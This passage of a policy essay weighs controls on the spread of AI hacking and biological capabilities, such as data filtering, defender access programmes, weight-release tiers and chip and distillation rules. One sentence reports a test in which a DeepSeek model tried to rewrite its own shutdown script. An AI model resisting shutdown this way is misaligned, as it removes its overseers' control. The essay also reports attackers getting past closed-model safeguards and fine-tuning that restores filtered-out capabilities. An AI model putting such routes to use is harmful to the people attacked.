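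Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. The ability to predict viral sequences was the hardest to recover, and restoring it cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model, about $14 for the model with 650 million weights, and about $1 for the one with 150 million. If the cost kept growing at that rate, restoring a model a hundred times larger than the largest one here would cost roughly $10,000 to $70,000. This is a very rough projection from small models, but a company or a well-funded group could afford even the higher figure.

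The price is so low partly because most of the sequences needed are already public. This is the main difference from the language models, for which assembling the data may cost more than the training. Maiwald and colleagues found that a model without data on one family of viruses learned little about it from other families. Filtering might therefore remain effective for longer with new kinds of data that scientists have not yet published.

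All these tests measure how well a model makes predictions about viruses, and no benchmark yet connects such scores to the ability to cause harm. The results also come from only one family of protein models and one genome model. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) provides some early evidence about ESM3-open itself. It reports that the model's internal values still separate viral proteins from those of cells, and that fine-tuning on viral sequences improves its predictions of them. The separation alone doesn't mean that ESM3-open understands viruses, since a model's internal values can also differ for a protein just because it is unlike anything in the training data.

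### Knowledge is easier to leave out than skill

Filtering training data has worked best for specific facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because such facts appear in only a small part of the data. They contrast these facts with tendencies such as toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise knowledge. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate.

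How much a developer removes also matters, because half of the text on a subject may be enough for a model to learn it. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the text from several other biology datasets. Yet Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way.

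Even in biology, models can use other data to learn part of what a filter removes. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its predictions for viral mutations improved enough to close 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so it stayed ahead.

Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out of training data because so much of it is ordinary programming knowledge. A developer could remove articles about exploits and lists of known flaws, but the model would still learn how memory works, how to read unfamiliar code and how to test a program until it breaks. A coding model needs those abilities to be useful. Mythos Preview became one of the best hacking models of its time even though Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks.

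Removing text from pretraining also would not stop a model from learning to hack through reinforcement learning, because a model that practises finding flaws can discover methods that nobody wrote down. GLM-5.3's hacking ability improved this way. Someone who downloaded a filtered coding model could try the same kind of training, although it would take more skill and computing power than fine-tuning on a ready-made set of documents.

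GRAM's cybersecurity module was trained on research papers, and Roland and colleagues measured how well the model could predict more text of that kind. The model could lose that ability and still be able to find a flaw in a browser.

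## What controls can achieve before a capability spreads

Developers can't yet keep hacking skill out of a good coding model, so most controls either delay its spread or help defenders use the delay. The preparation window is the time between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it becomes available without safeguards. It is useful only if defenders can finish their repairs within that time.

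### The window as a sum

For flaws in software, the calculation is a subtraction:

time to spare = lag − time to notice − time to find the flaws − time to fix them − time to install the fixes

The lag between Mythos Preview and an open-weight model was about 143 days, from the announcement on 7 April 2026 to the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August. Anthropic's launch partners had Mythos Preview from the start, so they needed no time to notice the capability, and they found their first ten thousand serious flaws in about 30 days. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by the model took two weeks to patch on average. By convention, the finder then waits about 45 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install the patch.

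| Case | Lag | Notice | Find | Fix | Install | Days to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch partner, average fix | 143 | 0 | 30 | 14 | 45 | 54 |
| Partner admitted on 2 June, average fix | 143 | 56 | 30 | 14 | 45 | −2 |
| Launch partner, fix takes 90 days | 143 | 0 | 30 | 90 | 45 | −22 |

The second row applies to the roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic invited in June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many of them work in power, water and health care. They started eight weeks late, which used up their whole margin. The third row uses 90 days because people who find a flaw usually allow that long for a fix before publishing the flaw anyway.

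The two-week average probably makes the first two rows look too good, because it includes only flaws that have already been patched. By 22 May, maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the reports were recent and some patches go unannounced, but several maintainers also said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Installing fixes probably also takes longer when many arrive together. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious flaws disclosed by notable organisations in June, 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

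The time available to fix flaws before attackers had the capability varied. Some flaws were fixed weeks before GLM-5.3 came out, but others were still unfixed when it did. Several groups of attackers didn't wait for the weights and got past the safeguards of closed models instead.

Anthropic is now trying to shorten the repair itself. From January 2027, it will publish serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90, and others after 45 (Anthropic, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the deadlines are shorter because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw in the meantime. If maintainers can meet the 30-day deadline, the 22-day shortfall in the third row becomes a 38-day margin. If they miss it, attackers get the details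 before the flaw is fixed.

There is some evidence of this rediscovery. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the software flaw tracking company VulnCheck, reports that Anthropic's public list of findings had two marked as duplicates in September and 1,670 in November. VulnCheck had warned that other people would find the flaws first. But Anthropic updates the list in occasional large batches, so some of the increase may be earlier duplicates that were recorded late.

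### Repairs that take years

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

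Nobody knows how long it will take an open-weight model to find the same weaknesses. If the lag is seven months, which is at the long end of most estimates for hacking, it would happen in July 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI would finish the switch just in time, but most other organisations would finish far too late. In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to complete the switch by 2035, which would be about eight years too late.

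Data that must stay secret needs stronger encryption early, because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a method is available. Changing the encryption later doesn't protect messages the attacker has already recorded. If a medical record has to stay private for ten years, the switch to stronger encryption needs to happen at least ten years before anyone can break the old encryption.

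The seven-month figure may be much too pessimistic, because a mathematical weakness is far from a practical attack. But two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third with a similar model could too, and other developers can learn from the announcement that there is something to find. When a repair takes years, defenders gain more from keeping the method secret than from working a few weeks faster. With software flaws, speed often matters more than secrecy, because each patch reveals the flaw.

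In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability first appearing and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". She argues that because the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling, permanently preventing its spread would require increasingly intrusive controls. But the first developers to reach it need a lot of money, so society gets some warning, which Toner says it should use to prepare.

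Toner's approach can still work for a repair that takes ten years if people start before the capability exists, although a buffer of a few months would be no help on its own. The US standards agency NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, so organisations that began switching then are in a much better position than they would seem from comparing a few months with ten years.

### Early access for defenders

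Project Glasswing lets selected defenders start work on the first day, but it doesn't lengthen the lag. By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws found by the project between April and July, and another 5,500 from scanning open-source software up to October (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026). Anthropic had rated more than 33,000 of them high or critical. The figures come from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic guesses that the true effect is at least five times larger. Outsiders can't check this, because much of the code is private.

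VulnCheck is much more critical, calculating that seven months after the launch, only 217 of Anthropic's 37,966 findings in open-source software were marked as fixed. Poireault (2026) reported the same criticism in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

That comparison is too harsh, because most of the 37,966 are only suspected flaws. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that by 2 November outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic listed 5,087 as disclosed to maintainers, and 217 is about 4% of those. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later count of 629 confirmed patches, or 12%. Many of the reports were only a few weeks old, but most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source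 projects were apparently still open three months after attackers could download GLM-5.3.

Companies that own their code did better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Volunteers have less time and must also sort through weak reports. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner and rated six as low severity. More people to check and fix flaws would help a project like this more than a better model for finding them.

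VulnCheck also points out that attackers have used only two of the 442 published flaws it attributes to Anthropic. This could mean the flaws were never very dangerous, or that defenders fixed them in time. Attackers ignore most published flaws, so the number is weak evidence for either view.

Early access also can't protect code that nobody has written yet. Mozilla had one of the best head starts, and GLM-5.3 still built exploits for six later versions of Firefox.

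OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, admits more people. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* contrasts it with Anthropic's tight restrictions on Mythos. According to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September. It also promised $1 billion in subsidised access and support, mostly for organisations that could not otherwise afford it, such as water utilities, local governments and small banks. OpenAI wants them to use this help within six months because it expects the "defender's window" to close.

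Daybreak has two access levels. Blue removes the filters around OpenAI's general models, and Red gives access to its specialised hacking models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results on a set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, answered 95.0%.

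Anthropic's three tiers work in a similar way. In a test with 50 hacking tasks, the safeguards in the lowest tier blocked 46. The middle tier blocked none, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards.

At these higher levels, OpenAI relies almost entirely on checks on its customers to prevent misuse. It verifies identities, monitors use and has required hardware security keys for individual accounts since September. An attacker who steals an approved account, or lies convincingly to get one, gains almost the full capability. Cisco Talos has already found hackers using what appeared to be stolen business accounts.

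Companies could reduce that risk by approving fewer customers, but then fewer defenders would benefit. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had about 200 partners after its June expansion. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. A defender who planned around the early end of that forecast would have been aiming for December, but GLM-5.3's weights came out less than three months after the forecast.

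### Conditions on releasing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy for deciding when to release a model's weights. The policy classifies each model separately for hacking, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model that is mediocre overall can therefore face extra checks if it is unusually capable in one of these areas.

程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes three levels:

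| Level | Where the model stands in a given area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | A "red-line" analysis of unacceptable harms, safeguards, tests without external filters, and approval by an ethics committee. DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
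| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | No release unless the red-line analysis finds a documented margin of safety |

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that DeepSeek approves models separately for use on its website and for download. A model could pass the first check and fail the second, because DeepSeek's filters stay on its servers when someone downloads the weights. In a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters, compared with 12% with them.

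DeepSeek's test without filters is still easier to pass than the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, because it leaves the refusals in the weights.

GLM-5.3 shows how DeepSeek's levels might work in practice, although it comes from a different company. It was far better than earlier open-weight models at building exploits but well behind Mythos 5, which would have made it L2. It scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 at finding flaws, which would have made it L3. Someone therefore has to decide which test counts, and DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numbers. It does not promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins.

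The comparison with models already available has the same weakness as all marginal-risk arguments, because the baseline moves. Once GLM-5.3 was public, a model slightly worse at hacking would have counted as L1 and needed no red-line analysis. The L3 boundary moves too, so a model equal to Mythos Preview would have been L3 in April but L2 by October, after closed models had pulled ahead. The policy is therefore better at keeping the newest capabilities closed for a while than at keeping any particular capability closed permanently. However, DeepSeek also records a release's cumulative contribution to risk, not only its marginal one, and the red-line analysis is supposed to set an absolute limit.

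刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including managers and people from the safety, legal and product teams. DeepSeek can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. 刘 doubts that a company will always keep voluntary promises when they conflict with its commercial interests. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that the restrictions can block a release at the top level, but the policy is so new that DeepSeek has not yet had to give up anything valuable because of it.

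In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that governments require tests for hacking, biology and alignment before the release of any sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed. This would address the problem that a competitor can publish what a more cautious developer has held back. The requirement would have to apply worldwide, including in China. Amodei thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-designed biological weapons because they would endanger China too.

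### Chips and remote computing

Chip controls are meant to lengthen the lag. US rules already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

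Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year. At that rate, a developer that loses half its computing power would have to wait roughly 3.6 months longer (12 × log₁₀(2)) for the requirement to fall to what it has left. One that loses 90% would wait roughly another year.

The early evidence points to a delay of similar size. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres. An open-weight model falls further behind the frontier every day until its successor arrives, so lengthening the gap from six months to 12 would add three months to the average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Three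 extra months would have turned the 22-day shortfall in the table into a surplus of about 70 days.

That is a worst-case forecast, and a company facing the rule has good reason to make the rule sound harmful. If other Chinese developers kept their computing power, the best open-weight model might arrive with almost no delay.

Chip controls also affect all capabilities alike, slowing down a model for translation as much as a model for hacking. A developer short of chips can still use the ones it has to train a model for hacking, as Z.ai did when it trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws. Amodei supports the controls mainly to stop authoritarian governments from building models more powerful than America's, and the effect on misuse is a side benefit. Whether anyone publishes the weights makes no difference to that main purpose.

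Export controls can also be applied to closed models, but the results are less predictable. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The rule against foreign access therefore also cut off American defenders. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right points in the process.

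### Rules on distillation and training compute

Amodei also wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, arguing that it lets Chinese developers get around the chip shortage. At the same tenfold yearly rate, a developer that lost a threefold advantage from distillation would need about six more months to reach a given level, or about five if chips also kept getting cheaper. Rules against distillation could delay a developer somewhat more than halving its computing power would.

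Enforcement is difficult because the accused developers immediately replaced the accounts that companies banned, and sanctions come after the training is done. Filters already keep most advanced hacking out of closed models' answers, so a crackdown on training with those answers would probably delay general ability more than hacking ability.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya raises a fairness objection, finding complaints about distillation hard to understand from an industry that has been sued for training on allegedly pirated books. This weakens the moral case against distillation but has little bearing on whether stopping it would lengthen the lag. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, suggests that closed developers sell distillation rights to American open-weight developers. This would make the practice legal and paid for, but it would also help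 open-weight models catch up faster.

A different approach is to regulate models by the compute used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Regulators can measure compute fairly easily, even before anyone knows what the model can do. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies. If most dangerous capabilities appear first in the largest general models, as Pilz and colleagues expect, the rule will cover the first developers to reach them.

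A compute threshold is less good at catching developers who reach a capability later. If a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today and the requirement falls tenfold a year, a new model could have it in just over a year and stay below the EU's threshold. Total compute also does not show what a developer used it for. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have the same base model, so their compute totals may be quite similar, yet one is more than twice as good as the other at building exploits.

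Small specialised models fall so far below the threshold that adjusting it would hardly help. AlphaFold's 10²⁰ operations are one hundred-thousandth of the EU's limit. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set a lower reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but AlphaFold's total is only a thousandth of that. A threshold low enough to include such models would cover an enormous number of ordinary research projects.

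### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026 these questions became a public argument about whether to restrict open weights at all. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, and American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. PPC Land reports that 77 organisations signed a letter defending open weights.

NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the text of that letter, accepts that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its best argument is that open weights improve security. Attackers will have advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability, and many more people can test a model and fix its problems if they can examine it. Relying on a few closed models also creates single points of failure. The Hugging Face break-in supports the point about defenders,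 since closed models refused to help the company and an open-weight one did.

Amodei agrees that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" and says Anthropic has never supported banning them as a category, but rejects the letter's assumption that wide access generally helps defenders more than attackers. Biology is the hardest case. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while Amodei expects defence to take years even if it goes well, as with the American programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. In the earlier sum, the repair time would be far longer than any lag yet measured. The letter has no specific answer to this, and Amodei has no direct evidence that models can give such help yet, so Amodei's proposal to test for it seems reasonable.

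Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed developers benefit from scrutiny of open ones, and that the Trump adviser David Sacks warned of rules that protect large companies from competition. NVIDIA sells the chips that people use to run open-weight models. OpenAI has been on both sides. Five days after that article, Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) listed it among the companies that had signed the letter.

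A ban on Chinese models in American companies might make sense as a way to reduce dependence on a rival country or to punish distillation, but it is a weak way to prevent hacking or biological attacks. Amodei makes the simplest objection, that people planning such attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Defenders would obey the ban, and Hugging Face would have had to find an alternative to GLM-5.2 to analyse its logs.

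Hedlin opposes a broader American ban on open weights because other countries would keep using Chinese models, and would rather have the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers who produce open-weight models that meet standards for ability and safety. Such models could spread better safeguards around the world. But nobody has yet shown that safeguards in published weights survive a determined attacker, and a safer American model doesn't remove the less safe ones that people have already downloaded.

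In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call for more effort on societal resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks. This means making attacks less likely to succeed and easier to recover from, regardless of the attacker or the model used. For example, the Rhysida affiliate's break-ins relied on leaked passwords and one unpatched flaw. Better passwords and faster updates would have stopped them even if the attacker's agent had been much more capable.

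Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI capabilities do. This is a problem for their own proposal, because resilience depends on people and organisations changing. The overloaded open-source maintainers are an example of this problem. If a society needs ten years to prepare and an open-weight model arrives in six months, the society has reason to want both resilience and a longer lag.

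### Choosing controls for hacking and for biology

Hacking capabilities have spread through general-purpose models, and developers of closed models reached the newest level first. This gives governments and companies a few months to act, at a small number of points. By contrast, academic groups and small companies often publish biological design tools straight away, and many of these tools are cheap to train.

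| Control | Hacking in general models | Specialised biological tools |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for defenders | Useful for organisations that can make repairs quickly | Little use if the tool is public from the first day |
| Conditions on releasing weights | Delay the spread if the leading open-weight developers all adopt them | Would have to cover many small groups |
| Limits on chips | Could add months to the lag | Almost none, because training needs so few chips |
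| Rules against distillation | Could slow followers, mostly in general ability | Little effect, because developers can train on biological data directly |
| Training-compute thresholds | Catch the first developers, then miss more and more of the followers | Miss most small models |
| Keeping dangerous data out of training | Hard, because hacking overlaps with ordinary programming | Can work while the data is scarce or private |
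| Resilience | Faster updates, better passwords, backups | Screening DNA orders, disease monitoring, faster vaccines |

In biology, controls are most promising before a tool exists and after someone has used it. Laboratories can limit who gets new data on dangerous viruses, but only before publishing it. Companies that make DNA to order can check who their customers are and what they are ordering. These checks do not depend on knowing which tool produced a design, but they may miss a new design that does not resemble anything on a list of known threats.

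Some skills will need both sets of controls. In the RAND tests, general-purpose agents operated specialised biological tools, and the open-weight agents were often as reliable as the closed ones. Filters on a closed model can stop its own customers from using a tool this way, but they can't stop someone who has downloaded both an open-weight agent and the tool. That person still has to get the DNA made, so controls on DNA synthesis could still stop them.
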